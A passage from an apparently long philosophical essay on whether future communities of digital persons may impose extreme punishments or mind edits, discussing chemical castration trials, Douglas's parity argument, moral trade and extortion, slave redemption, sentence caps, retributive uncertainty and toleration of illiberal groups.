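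Poland makes chemical castration compulsory for some offenders, while Germany and Denmark use it only on volunteers, according to the BBC's *Chemical castration for sex offenders to be trialled in 20 prisons*. British ministers were still considering compulsion in August 2026. Belinda Winder, who has evaluated the British programme, objected that prisons would have to screen a huge number of people to find the few who might benefit, and that offenders might lose trust in it (Digi24's *Castrarea chimică voluntară pentru infractori sexuali*). Singapore may consider the drugs if there is evidence that they reduce crime, according to Lok's *What is chemical castration?* (2026).

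Such evidence is scarce. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research, searched up to July 2014 for randomised trials of drugs for sexual offenders. It found seven, with 138 male participants in total and usable data on 123. Trials this small could detect only a very large effect on reoffending.

A better trial followed in Sweden. Landgren, Malki and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Gonadotropin-Releasing Hormone Antagonist on Risk of Committing Child Sexual Abuse*, studied 52 men with paedophilic disorder who had asked for help. Half received degarelix, a prostate-cancer drug that cuts testosterone to castration levels within three days, and half a placebo. The researchers scored each man's risk of abusing a child from 0 to 15, with up to three points in each of five areas. After two weeks, the average had fallen from 7.4 to 4.4 on the drug and from 7.8 to 6.6 on the placebo,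 a difference of 1.8 points. These were the results after ten weeks:

| Area | Change on degarelix | Change on placebo | Effect of the drug (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk score | 7.3 to 3.6 | 7.8 to 6.2 | −2.2 (−3.6 to −0.7) |
| Paedophilic disorder | 2.4 to 0.8 | 2.6 to 2.1 | −1.1 (−1.8 to −0.4) |
| Sexual preoccupation | 1.6 to 0.4 | 1.6 to 1.2 | −0.8 (−1.3 to −0.3) |
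| Self-rated risk | 1.0 to 0.2 | 1.2 to 0.9 | −0.5 (−1.0 to 0.0) |
| Impaired self-regulation | 1.5 to 1.4 | 1.4 to 1.2 | 0.1 (−0.5 to 0.8) |
| Low empathy | 0.8 to 0.8 | 1.0 to 0.8 | 0.2 (−0.2 to 0.6) |

The researchers had decided in advance that a fall of five points would be clinically significant. Only the highest-risk subgroup, six men of whom three took the drug, reached it. Two men on degarelix went to hospital with suicidal thoughts. The scores relied mainly on the men's own reports, and many of the men could probably guess which treatment they had received, because 22 of the 25 on the drug had a reaction at the injection site, compared with one on the placebo. Landgren and colleagues acknowledge that they hadn't checked the scores against actual rates of abuse.

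Later work hasn't settled the matter. Culos, Di Grazia and Meneguzzo (2024), in *Pharmacological Interventions in Paraphilic Disorders*, reviewed 28 studies and found that effects varied and the research was of poor quality. Winder, Grubin and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Management of Problematic Sexual Arousal for People With a Sexual Conviction*, call the results of 16 years of treatment in England and Wales promising, but their evidence comes from cohort studies, case studies and interviews. Adebahr, Görts Öberg and colleagues (2024), in *A randomized controlled add-on trial of fluoxetine and cognitive behavioral therapy*, describe the design of a new trial but don't report whether the treatment works.

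Even if these drugs work well, they do far less than rewrite a mind. Degarelix weakened one drive in men who wanted it weakened, and left their empathy and self-control largely unchanged. No drug can remove a man's hatred of a particular person or make him sorry for a particular killing. A digital person's mind is data, so an editor could in principle change any part of it. But the editor would first have to identify which data made up the hatred, and nobody knows how hard that would be.

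### Douglas's argument from prison

Most writers on these treatments have assumed that an offender must consent to them. The best-known challenge to this assumption comes from an Oxford philosopher, Thomas Douglas (2014), in *Criminal Rehabilitation Through Medical Intervention*. He argues by parity with imprisonment, roughly as follows:

1. Someone who commits a serious crime can lose enough of his right to free movement that the state may imprison him without his consent.
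2. Rehabilitation may be an important enough aim to justify doing so.
3. If it is, the state needs his consent to a safe injection with the same aim only if his right against the injection is harder to lose than his right to free movement.
4. The obvious attempts to show that it is harder to lose all fail.

Douglas has in mind a decent prison that restricts inmates' movement and social contact but is no more dangerous than life outside. He asks readers to imagine two women who each carry a deadly virus. To stop them infecting others, the authorities must quarantine one for three months and give the other a safe injection. Both refuse. It isn't clear that the injection needs the stronger justification, and Douglas leans towards thinking the quarantine does. An injection also needn't do more harm than prison, which breaks up relationships and ends careers.

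He discusses only injected drugs, and he says compulsory treatment might still be wrong for other reasons. He also thinks committing a crime doesn't make anyone liable to torture.

Barn (2016), in *Can Medical Interventions Serve as ‘Criminal Rehabilitation’?*, points out that the argument depends on imprisonment being justified. Someone who accepts the parity but finds forced treatment abhorrent could conclude that imprisonment is wrong too. Shaw (2016), in *The Right to Bodily Integrity and the Rehabilitation of Offenders*, examines the more common reply, that imprisonment restricts only movement, whereas an injection enters the body. Tesink, Douglas and colleagues (2023), in *Neurointerventions in Criminal Justice*, explain that the scope of the right to bodily integrity is unsettled. *Neurointerventions and Informed Consent* finds serious problems with principled defences of the consent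 requirement, but allows that the way states now use compulsory treatment may support it.

A digital person has no body to inject, so much of this dispute doesn't apply to him. His main protection would have to be a right to mental integrity, or freedom from interference with the mind itself. Douglas thinks this is the most promising defence of consent, but he doubts it will succeed because little work has been done on which influences the right would forbid. It couldn't forbid them all, since teachers and advertisers often change people's minds without violating anyone's rights.

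In *Crimes Against Minds*, the German legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel defend a right to mental self-determination. They distinguish influences that a person takes in through the senses and can think about, such as an argument, from those that alter the mind directly, such as a drug slipped into someone's coffee. Douglas observes that prison can also change people without engaging their reasoning, since years of monotony may affect the brain. That blurs the distinction, but such damage is a side effect of prison, whereas changing the mind is the purpose of an edit.

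Rewriting a digital prisoner's temper differs from changing the weather in his simulation, although both change data. He can respond to bad weather in his own way, but an edit to his temper changes how he responds to everything. The parity argument therefore gives a community much less support for editing unwilling minds than for giving injections.

### Release in return for treatment

A community could avoid forcing edits on offenders by offering to release any who accept one. Douglas quotes critics of a similar offer to human prisoners, who call it inherently coercive because nobody chooses freely between taking a drug and serving a long prison term.

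In 2012 the Danish philosopher Jesper Ryberg examined three objections to such offers: that the treatment is unacceptable in itself, that prison puts improper pressure on the choice, and that treated offenders escape the punishment they deserve. He argued that all three fail. People do make valid decisions under pressure, as when a patient agrees to surgery to save her life.

Whether an offer is coercive seems to depend on what happens to someone who refuses. If the offender in the murder case must choose between an edit and 1,000 years of pain, his consent is no more valid than if he had handed over his wallet at gunpoint, because the community has no right to inflict that pain. If he would otherwise serve a fair term in a decent prison, the offer leaves him everything he was entitled to and adds an option. A framework keeper would therefore have to cap punishments before it could trust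 anyone's consent to an edit.

Even a lawful and fairly mild alternative to punishment is unjustified if the accused did nothing wrong. In 1952 a British court convicted the mathematician Alan Turing of gross indecency for a sexual relationship with another man, and he accepted hormone injections to avoid prison.

Banning all such offers would also deny edits to the offenders who want to change. *Do Criminal Offenders Have a Right to Neurorehabilitation?* argues that they have a moral right to the offer. The keeper could require editors to store the original mind, so that a digital person could reverse an edit he regretted. But an editor could undermine this safeguard by also making him content with the result.

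### Less violence, more remorse, or an earlier self

Removing a violent disposition is the edit closest to what doctors attempt now. The offender would keep his memories and most of his character, so most theories of personal identity imply that he would survive. He might well prefer the edit to 20 years in prison. But the disposition may be hard to separate from the rest of his character. A man who can't get angry enough to hit anyone might also be unable to defend his child. A community could also "cure" dissidents by classifying their defiance as aggression. Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", and hospitals confined and drugged them.

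Adding remorse would leave even more of the offender intact. On Duff's view, punishment should help a wrongdoer repent, but a man who feels sorry only because an editor adjusted a setting hasn't repented. It would be better to increase his capacity for sympathy and then let him think about his victim, though he might still feel nothing. Installed remorse could also be worse than prison. Ordinary guilt usually eases as people make amends, but an editor could make guilt permanent and unbearable, and the offender would go on suffering after his release. Any limit on the intensity of pain should therefore cover guilt too. An apostate edited to feel ashamed of leaving the faith would probably return to it in tears, and the community might take her tears as proof that it had been right.

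A community could restore a murderer to a state from before the crime without understanding how minds work, by deleting him and running an old backup. Whether he survives depends partly on how much he loses. Losing a week is like the amnesia that can follow a blow to the head. But for someone running at a million times normal speed, a backup made 12 hours earlier would be 1,369 subjective years out of date. Deleting everything since then seems closer to execution than to treatment, and many people would choose prison instead.

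Replacing a murderer with an earlier backup is also a poor way to prevent murder. The backup would keep the murderer's temper and perhaps his grudge, so it might kill too. And it couldn't sincerely apologise for a murder committed after it was saved.

Restoration would work alarmingly well against apostates. The community could run an earlier version of the apostate that still believed, and restore it again whenever she lost her faith. She would never know this had happened, and an inspector looking for suffering would find a contented believer, so a cap on suffering alone would not protect her.

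### Has the edited offender escaped justice?

A positive retributivist will object that an edited murderer escapes the punishment he deserves. He could kill someone, accept an edit and go home the same day, harmless and happy. If deep psychological change reduces blame, as Khoury and Matheson think, the problem is worse, because he could order a thorough edit himself and deserve no punishment by the time he reached court.

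One answer is to have the offender serve a capped punishment first and then choose whether to accept treatment. This punishes the person who committed the crime before any edit has changed him. For humans, this delays treatment by years. A fast enough digital person could serve a 20-year sentence in minutes, so the delay would hardly matter to anyone outside.

People who think punishment exists only to prevent crime will find those 20 years cruel if an edit would have made him safe on the first day. Morris's range of "not undeserved" sentences suggests a compromise. If the range for a murder is 10 to 20 years, an offender who accepts treatment could serve 10. This puts some pressure on him to agree, but much less than an offer of immediate release would, and he still serves a sentence that a retributivist can accept.

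Offenders must also be free to refuse treatment. If a community kept every untreated offender locked up after his sentence, it would in effect be punishing refusal. It should detain him longer only if he is still dangerous, and then in comfort. With these protections, the hybrid seems fair for murder. It should not be used in the apostasy case, because leaving a faith deserves no punishment and needs no treatment.

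### Repairs that prolong the pain

Editing tools could also make a punishment more severe. A jailer could use them to keep a prisoner from growing numb, losing his mind or forgetting what he did, and each edit could pass for medical care.

Courts have already faced a human version of the problem. The US Constitution forbids executing a prisoner who is too insane to understand why he is being put to death. In 2003 a federal appeals court nevertheless let Arkansas execute Charles Singleton, a murderer whose psychosis was under control only because the prison forcibly medicated him. The state executed him the following year.

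A community that wanted its prisoners to understand their punishment would have a similar reason to restore their sanity, perhaps dozens of times in 1,000 years. Forbidding all treatment would also be cruel, since a prisoner who is losing his mind may be desperate for help. The keeper could let jailers cure anyone a punishment had driven mad, on condition that they never resumed that punishment.

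## Could outsiders pay a community not to punish?

A keeper that limits edits and punishments forces its rules on communities that may hate them. Outsiders might be able to stop a punishment without force by offering the community something it wants more. In the murder case, the court might give up the 1,000 years of pain in return for computing power, territory or a change in how the outsiders behave.

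### Trade between people who disagree

In *Moral Trade* (2015), the philosopher Toby Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by the parties' different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants fewer animals to suffer. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty, and he eats meat because he doesn't think animals matter. Paul agrees to give up meat if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Neither would have done this for the other's cause alone, but both think the deal makes the world better. Ord also counts deals in which one side gains only money, as when Victoria pays someone to stop eating meat. Outsiders could likewise offer a community either money or support for a cause it values in return for not punishing.

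Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is lack of trust, which he divides into two kinds. Factual trust concerns whether the other side is keeping the deal. Inspections can help, and so can a deposit that either side loses if it cheats. Counterfactual trust concerns what the other side would have done without the deal. Paul might have been about to give up meat anyway, whereas a greengrocer is very unlikely to have given his vegetables away. Contract law can't settle what Paul would have done, and Ord points out that Paul may not know himself.

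### The price of a sentence

Suppose that a community values carrying out a sentence at 10 units of some resource, and that outsiders would give up to 100 units to prevent it. At a price of *p*,

community's gain = *p* − 10

outsiders' gain = 100 − *p*.

Any price between 10 and 100 leaves both sides better off by their own values. Where they settle depends on how they bargain. The mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the price that maximises the product of the two gains. Here that price is 55.

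The community may then notice that outsiders pay more to prevent worse punishments. Suppose it can spend 5 units on legislating a sentence ten times as bad, which outsiders would give 1,000 to prevent. The community cares no more about this sentence than about the old one:

| | Old sentence | Harsher sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the punishment to the community | 10 | 10 |
| Most that outsiders would pay | 100 | 1,000 |
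| Price by Nash's rule | 55 | 505 |
| Cost of changing the law | 0 | 5 |
| Community's gain | 45 | 490 |

The outsiders still think the deal is worthwhile, since they pay 505 to prevent something they consider twice as bad as losing that sum. But they have paid 450 more than they would have under the old law, and in return they have only prevented a punishment that nobody wanted until they offered to pay.

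Ord saw that moral trade could reward bad behaviour. A man who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat, hoping someone would pay him to stop. Ord doubted this would make things worse overall, because people would stop making offers if they believed the offers did harm. This seems too optimistic, because the harm may come later and fall on somebody else. A person who can save one prisoner today has a strong reason to pay, even if five other communities pass harsher laws next year as a result. Families pay ransoms to kidnappers for the same reason, although each ransom makes kidnapping more profitable.

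### Newcomers and a fixed budget

Payments could also attract communities that had never punished anyone harshly. Suppose that 20 communities each plan one sentence a year, and that outsiders have 550 units a year to spend. At a price of 55, they can prevent ten sentences. If *n* new communities adopt the same penal code and carry out every sentence that nobody buys, then

sentences carried out = 20 + *n* − 10.

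With no newcomers, the payments halve the number of sentences, from 20 to 10. With ten newcomers, 20 people suffer, as many as if the outsiders had paid nothing. With 30 newcomers, 40 people suffer. On these assumptions, paying increases suffering whenever the newcomers outnumber the sentences the payments prevented.

Harsher laws can have the same effect without any newcomers. If all 20 communities make their sentences ten times as bad, the budget will prevent only one of those sentences, and the other 19 will cause as much suffering as 190 of the old ones. The communities don't profit from this on average, because only one of them gets paid. But any community that held back would expect a harsher one to take the money. If just one community escalated, outsiders could prevent as much suffering by paying it 505 as by paying ten milder communities 550.

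### Slave redemption

Aid groups faced a similar worry in Sudan. From the mid-1990s, Christian Solidarity International, a Swiss-based charity, paid to free southern Sudanese whom raiders had enslaved during the civil war. Critics feared that the money would finance more raids. The economists Dean Karlan and Alan Krueger examined this fear in a chapter of Appiah and Bunzl's *Buying Freedom* (2007).

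Their analysis uses supply and demand. When redeemers buy slaves, the price rises. This encourages raiders to capture more people, but it also discourages buyers who want slaves to keep. If a small rise in price leads to *s* more captures and *d* fewer purchases by slave owners, then

new captures per person redeemed = *s* / (*s* + *d*).

This fraction can't exceed one, so freeing ten people leads to at most ten new enslavements, and probably fewer. Redemption works best when raiders can't capture anyone else. In a textbook example, Macmillan's *Slave Redemption Works Best*, the supply is fixed at 1,000 slaves and redeemers drive the price from $15 to $50. Slave owners then want only 200, so the redeemers free the other 800.

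A market in sentences would probably work less well. Redeemers in Sudan paid roughly a standard price per person, so a slaver couldn't earn more by being crueller. The economists' model also assumes that every captive finds a buyer, but a community whose offer nobody accepts might carry out the sentence to make next year's threat more frightening.

A programme that reduces the number of people punished can still put more people in danger. *Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves*, by Rogers and Swinnerton, models a market in which buyers and sellers need time to find each other. In the model, buying slaves' freedom can slow the flow of people into slavery while increasing the number whom raiders capture. Similarly, a religious community might arrest more apostates to sell their release. More people would then spend time in a cell expecting the simulated hell, even though fewer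 would enter it.

### Telling trade from extortion

A community that takes payment not to punish someone is trading if it would have carried out the punishment even with no buyer. If it threatens the punishment only because outsiders might pay to prevent it, it is extorting them.

The American legal scholar Sam Fox Krauss (2019), in *Moral Market Design*, recalls the case of Toby, a pet rabbit whose owner threatened on a website in 2005 to kill and eat him unless people sent $50,000. Eating a rabbit is legal, but the owner apparently wanted the money rather than a meal. Krauss thinks courts could block such threats using the doctrine of abuse of right, under which they consider an owner's purpose. A landowner may build an ugly fence for privacy, but a court may forbid the same fence if he built it to make his neighbours pay for its removal. Similarly, a keeper could strike down penalties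 that a community had enacted to raise money.

It would be hard to tell whether a community threatened punishment because it thought the punishment just or because it wanted to be paid. An extortionist community would appeal to scripture and justice, as a sincere one would, and might carry out some sentences to make its threats believable. Legislators might also have mixed motives, sincerely wanting ten years of pain for a murderer and adding another ninety to attract payment. Outsiders could check whether penalties rose after the first payment, but a sincere community might have raised them then anyway.

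Better evidence would come from punishments that the community believed no outsider knew about, because a secret punishment puts no pressure on anybody. But only inspectors with full access to the computers could find it. Without such evidence, buyers can be deceived. In 2002 journalists reported that some of the "slaves" whom foreigners had paid to free in Sudan were local people pretending to be slaves, though Christian Solidarity International disputed the charge.

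Krauss proposes a legal market in which people pay others to stop doing what the buyers consider immoral. He limits it to sellers who are morally indifferent to the act, because he doesn't want money to tempt people into violating their own principles. For example, an omnivore may sell a promise to eat no meat, but nobody may be paid to leave their religion.

Under this rule, a community that believed it had a duty to punish couldn't accept payment not to, but one that punished only to get money could, unless some rule against extortion stopped it. A better candidate for payment would be a community that thinks a murderer deserves pain but doesn't think that anyone must inflict it. Reiman's argument that victims may forgive implies that a community can hold this view. Another would be a community that punishes harshly only to deter crime, since it could spend the payment on more police.

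### Compromise and threats in the far future

The case for bargaining is strongest when the alternative is a fight for control. In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Brian Tomasik imagines two movements racing to build a powerful AI that will let the winner decide everything. One wants to preserve wild nature, including the pain in it, and the other wants to reduce that pain. If victory is worth 100 to each side and each has an even chance, each can expect 50. They could instead agree to keep the large animals and some of every species, while removing most of the suffering. If each side values that outcome at 60, both should prefer it to the fight.

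A religious community might similarly keep a vast model of hell but use characters that feel nothing, if outsiders gave it something else it wanted. Tomasik suggests that people whose only goal is to reduce suffering could give up stars and planets in exchange for others not running computations that suffer. He admits that such bargains reflect how much power each party has, whether or not we think they are fair. Prisoners have no power, so they benefit only if somebody powerful cares about them.

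In Forethought's essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill are also hopeful about trade. They expect superintelligent AI to make contracts much easier to enforce, and think a minority that cared about digital minds could buy those minds considerably better treatment. But they warn that threats could undo these gains. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob pays her, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, whether he pays or not.

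Carried-out threats could matter even if they were rare. Suppose that a unit of resources spent on a threat does *k* times as much harm as the same unit could otherwise do good. If a fraction *f* of all resources goes to carrying out threats and the rest does good, then

total value = (1 − *f*) − *kf*.

Net value falls to zero when *f* = 1/(1 + *k*). If *k* is 99, spending 1% of resources on carried-out threats cancels all the good that the other 99% does. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that small amounts could be this damaging only if bad things weigh more heavily than good ones or take far fewer resources to produce. If *k* is 1, the same 1% destroys 2% of the value.

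They also point out that people with good moral views may be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. The two philosophers acknowledge that they haven't studied the problem closely. Little public research exists, partly because describing threats may give people ideas.

### When money makes people angrier

A sincere community may also regard outsiders' offer as an insult. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested this with 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each participant read a hypothetical peace deal that required a painful concession. One version for settlers had Israel give up 99% of the West Bank. A randomly assigned third of the participants read only this basic deal. Another third read the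 same deal with a material benefit added, such as a billion dollars a year from the United States for a century. For the rest, the other side also gave up something sacred to it, such as the Palestinian claim to a right of return.

The researchers called participants moral absolutists if they rejected any trade-off on the issue, however great the benefit to their people. This group included 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and roughly 80% of the refugees. Adding a material benefit made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against the deal. It had the opposite effect on participants who opposed the concession but were not absolutists. A symbolic sacrifice by the other side made absolutists less hostile. It cut the odds of intense anger and disgust by about half among students, and the odds of intense support for violence by three quarters among settlers.

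These participants were reacting to imaginary deals about land and recognition, so the results may not carry over to real offers about punishment. But the pattern fits other evidence. *What Sustains Wars*, a later review, warns that programmes to buy off committed extremists could backfire. Pelc, in *Who's Afraid of Moral Trade?*, surveyed about 4,300 Americans before the 2024 election and found large majorities open to moral trades over party donations and abortion campaigns. People with strong views and more religious people were less open to them. A community that ran a simulated hell for apostates would probably have many members of both kinds.

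Outsiders might do better by giving up something they value. In the apostasy case, they could stop making entertainment that mocks the community's prophet, if the community agreed to stop tormenting apostates. They could also honour a murderer's victim or apologise for an old wrong.

Krauss suggests paying people to learn about an issue rather than to change their behaviour. Some animal charities do this by paying people to watch films about factory farming. Outsiders could similarly pay a community's members to spend an hour watching one of its prisoners. This might harden some viewers, but the fee needn't rise with the cruelty of the punishment, so the community would have much less reason to legislate a worse one.

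### Blood money

Money can be acceptable when a community's own tradition provides for it. In classical Islamic law, a murder victim's family may demand the killer's execution, forgive him, or accept blood money (diya). The Qur'an (2:178) presents this choice as a mercy from God, so a family that takes the money needn't feel that it has sold its principles.

Outsiders sometimes pay to prevent an execution. In 2024 people from the Indian state of Kerala raised about $4 million to save Abdul Rahim, a driver on death row in Saudi Arabia over the death of a disabled boy in his care. The boy's family accepted the money, and a Saudi court lifted the death sentence.

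Blood money is less open to abuse than the payments in the model because only a family that has lost someone can claim it. Nobody can become eligible just by passing a law. The price can still climb to whatever sympathisers can raise, and a rich killer can escape a penalty that a poor one suffers. Blood money would also help only in the murder case, because jurists have generally treated apostasy as an offence against God, which no family can settle for money.

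### Rules for buyers

Outsiders could limit payment to improvements on a baseline fixed at an early date. The Amazon Fund, through which Norway and other donors reward Brazil for protecting its rainforest, measures progress against average deforestation in earlier years. For punishment, the baseline could be what each community actually carried out before anyone proposed paying, which would exclude savage laws that no court had ever applied.

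A baseline rewards communities that were cruel early and gives nothing to those that were always mild. It also goes out of date. After fifty years, a community might have abolished the punishment by itself, and the outsiders would be paying for nothing. Ord thinks counterfactual trust is easiest over short periods, such as a year. But a community whose members run at a million times normal speed lives through a million subjective years in that time, so its baseline could be obsolete within hours.

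Buyers could also refuse to pay to stop any penalty introduced after the baseline date, or any penalty in a community founded since then. If everyone believed them, nobody would have a financial reason to invent new punishments. But buyers would have to keep refusing while a real prisoner suffers, and one soft-hearted buyer could undermine the refusal for all the others. Enforceable contracts might help, because buyers could agree in advance to forfeit a large deposit if they paid. A refusal would not deter fanatics, who would punish without being paid.

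Under a cap, a community could not sell an agreement to forgo the worst sentences. Krauss allows people to accept payment for not doing something only if they have a legal right to do it, and no community would have a right to inflict 1,000 years of pain. Suppose outsiders would pay at most 30 to prevent the harshest lawful sentence, and the community valued imposing it at 10. By Nash's rule the price would be 20, so the community would gain only 10 by selling. It might still raise a five-year sentence to the legal maximum in the hope of payment, but no further.

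A keeper could combine the cap with a single payment to communities that already had harsher penalties. Britain did something similar in 1833, when it abolished slavery in most of its empire and set aside £20 million for the slave owners. The payment couldn't attract new slave owners because the same law ended slavery. Many people find it shameful that the owners received the money and the people they had enslaved received nothing. A keeper could avoid that injustice by compensating the prisoners as well.

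Moral trade would still be useful below the cap. Outsiders could pay a community to reduce a 20-year sentence to 12, or to give its prisoners better company. No cap would apply beyond the keeper's reach, and payment might be the only peaceful way to help there. Outsiders would then have to rely on the baseline and on their own refusal to pay for anything new.

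## May a cap bind communities that reject it?

Payment works only on communities that will sell. To protect prisoners in a community that refuses every offer, the keeper would have to impose a cap that the community never accepted. The case for doing so has four premises:

1. Extreme punishment gravely harms someone who can't escape it.
2. The verdict may be wrong, and so may the theory of desert behind the sentence.
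3. If either is wrong, nobody can undo the suffering.
4. A community under a cap keeps most of its penal code.

If all four are true, a cap prevents a grave and possibly undeserved harm with a limited loss of self-government. Someone could accept all four and still hold that outsiders may never interfere, but few people would apply that rule to slavery.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The community's usual reply, that the murderer could have avoided the pain by not killing, doesn't justify every possible penalty, because a state that boiled people alive for illegal parking could say the same to motorists. The reply also doesn't apply to an innocent prisoner, who is punished despite not having killed anyone.

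The community might instead deny that computed prisoners feel anything, and outsiders may be unable to prove that they do. But if the community sincerely believed that the prisoners felt nothing, it would have no retributive reason to run the prison, since an unfeeling program can't suffer what a murderer deserves.

The third premise looks weaker for digital persons than for humans. If a court discovered that it had punished an innocent person, it could restore him from a backup made on the day of his arrest, and he would remember none of his thousand years of pain. It could also give him ten thousand happy years in compensation, whereas a state cannot compensate a man it has hanged. But the pain would still have happened, even if he forgot it. Compensation is a better remedy, but it depends on somebody finding the mistake, and being able to compensate an innocent person afterwards does not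 make it permissible to torture him.

### How sure must a retributivist be?

Courts demand proof beyond reasonable doubt because verdicts can be wrong. Kolber argues that retributivists who demand this proof of guilt should also ask how sure they are of everything else that must be true for punishment to be just. He lists nine claims. Four are general: people have free will, wrongdoers deserve to suffer or be punished, courts can assess what someone deserves, and a state may impose it. The other five concern the particular case: the offender did what the court says he did, it was wrong, the police and the court treated him fairly, the costs of punishing him don't grossly exceed the benefits, and the sentence is not disproportionate.

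Suppose that she is 95% sure of each claim, given the ones before it. Her confidence in all nine together is then

0.95⁹ = 63%.

The expected undeserved suffering depends on the length of the sentence as well as on her confidence:

| Confidence in each claim | Confidence in all nine | Expected undeserved years in a 20-year sentence | Expected undeserved years in a 1,000-year sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
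| 99% | 91% | 1.7 | 86 |
| 95% | 63% | 7.4 | 370 |
| 90% | 39% | 12.3 | 613 |

The last two columns treat a sentence as wholly undeserved if any claim is false. This exaggerates the danger, because someone who doesn't deserve 1,000 years might still deserve ten.

The legal theorist Larry Solum objected that the nine claims depend on one another, so Kolber can't simply multiply their probabilities. Kolber answers that he asks readers to rate each claim assuming the earlier ones are true, which makes the multiplication legitimate. A more serious problem is that the argument seems to rule out ordinary sentences too. Kolber observes that a retributivist who wanted to be quite confident of not over-punishing might have to give murderers two months. The case for a cap needs only the weaker conclusion that a thousand-year sentence risks far more undeserved suffering than a twenty-year one.

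*What Unconditional Credence in Individual Desert Claims Does Retributivism Require?*, a reply to Kolber, argues that retributivism forbids punishing people we know don't deserve it, but doesn't forbid taking the risk that someone we punish doesn't deserve it. Similarly, a health service may distribute a vaccine that is sure to kill somebody in a large population, as long as it can't know whom. On this view, even a 50% chance that an offender deserves punishment can be enough if punishing him does sufficient good, such as preventing crime. This is a strong defence of ordinary prison terms, but it gives much less support to 1,000 years of pain, because the later centuries would have to prevent enough crime to justify the added risk.

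Another reply, *Humility, Not Doubt*, rejects the percentages. We can't test moral claims the way we test factual ones, and disagreement about them doesn't show that they are false. We can only see how well they fit our other convictions and stay open to a better argument. A community could accept all this and keep its severe code with a clear conscience. But anyone who admits that a better argument may turn up has a reason to avoid sentences that it would be too late to correct by then.

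Retributivists can also answer that punishing people less than they deserve is an injustice. Reiman's lower limit is meant to stop courts from trivialising crimes such as murder. Walen's *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* gives a "balanced" retributive account of the standard of proof, which weighs failing to punish the guilty against punishing the innocent. If both errors matter, doubt isn't automatically a reason for leniency.

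Kolber relies on the common retributivist view that undeserved punishment is a worse error than too little punishment. A community that counted the two errors as equally bad could resist his argument. Even so, too little punishment is easier to correct, especially when the person punished never ages. If the cap turns out to be too low, the murderer will still be alive and the community could in principle impose the rest of the punishment he deserves, but it can't undo years of undeserved pain.

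### Toleration and its limits

Under a cap, a community still decides what counts as a crime, how to try people for it, and which of the permitted penalties to impose. But the fourth premise measures the community's loss by how much of its legal code survives, and members may care most about the part the cap forbids. Whether they must give it up depends on how far toleration extends.

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka, in *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), distinguishes between external protections, which shield a minority from the majority's decisions, and internal restrictions, which limit the basic liberties of a group's own members. He defends many external protections but thinks liberals should oppose internal restrictions. A simulated hell for apostates is an extreme internal restriction.

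Kymlicka thinks liberals should usually support reformers inside illiberal groups and offer incentives, rather than impose liberal principles on them. He makes an exception for gross and systematic violations of human rights, such as slavery, genocide or mass torture. In less extreme cases, he would consider how serious the violation is, how far the members agree with it, whether dissenters can leave, and what the group and the state have agreed in the past. The apostasy case falls within his exception if the community punishes apostates in large numbers. Even if it punishes only a few, the harm is extreme and the people suffering it can't leave.

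The American philosopher John Rawls was more tolerant. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that liberal countries should accept "decent" peoples as equals, even if they are neither liberal nor democratic. His invented example, Kazanistan, reserves its highest offices for Muslims. A decent people must be peaceful, consult all its main groups, and respect a short list of human rights, including personal security, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience. Liberal countries shouldn't penalise such a people for being illiberal, but a society that violates these rights loses its claim to be left alone.

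Kymlicka and Rawls therefore both allow outsiders to act against a simulated hell, at least when it is large. They give less support to limiting how long people can be imprisoned in comfort. Rawls might well have considered a people decent even if it imprisoned murderers for 10,000 years in pleasant conditions, so the keeper would need the argument from error to justify that part of the cap.

The community can object that these "basic" rights are really liberal morality, and that the keeper calls its cap neutral while siding with people who think preventing agony matters more than giving murderers what they deserve. The community is right that the cap isn't neutral. Rawls held that his list of rights wasn't peculiarly liberal because decent peoples accept it too, but he defined "decent" partly by acceptance of the list, so his argument won't persuade a community that rejects it. The keeper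 would do better to admit that it is enforcing a moral judgment, as it also does when it stops communities from raiding one another.

One argument for binding these communities is that nearly all of them would want their neighbours to obey a cap. A neighbour might regard a community's faith as a crime and obtain a copy of one of its members to punish. A few fanatics might say that they would deserve the same hell if their own faith were false. The British philosopher R. M. Hare described a similar fanatic, a Nazi who would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. Appeals to fairness would not move such people, but the prisoner in their hell may not agree that a false faith deserves this punishment.

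### A working cap on tribal sentences

The community may also fear that an authority that can set a maximum punishment will one day set a minimum. Something like this happened in the United States. In 1881 Crow Dog, a Lakota man, killed a chief named Spotted Tail, and the two families settled the matter with $600, eight horses and a blanket. Federal officials thought this far too lenient, and a territorial court sentenced him to hang. The Supreme Court freed him in 1883, objecting that such a trial "measures the red man's revenge by the maxims of the white man's morality". Two years later, Congress gave federal courts power over murder and other major crimes by American Indians on reservations.

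Congress later set a maximum in the Indian Civil Rights Act of 1968. The current version bars tribes from inflicting cruel and unusual punishments and usually limits the sentence for one offence to a year in prison and a $5,000 fine. Congress raised the limit on prison terms from six months to a year in 1986. In 2010 it allowed up to three years in some cases, in response to high rates of violent crime in Indian country, according to the Tribal Court Clearinghouse. To go above one year, a tribe must show that the defendant has a previous conviction for a comparable offence or that federal or state law would punish such an offence by more than a year. It must also guarantee the defendant an effective lawyer. The total sentence for one proceeding can't exceed nine years.

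In *Santa Clara Pueblo v. Martinez* (1978), a decade after the Act passed, the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide who could enforce it. Julia Martinez, a member of a Pueblo community in New Mexico, had married a Navajo. The Pueblo refused to admit her children as members, though it admitted the children of men who married outsiders. Its lawyer told the Court that the rule was essential to the Pueblo's cultural and religious heritage, and that the children could have registered as Navajo.

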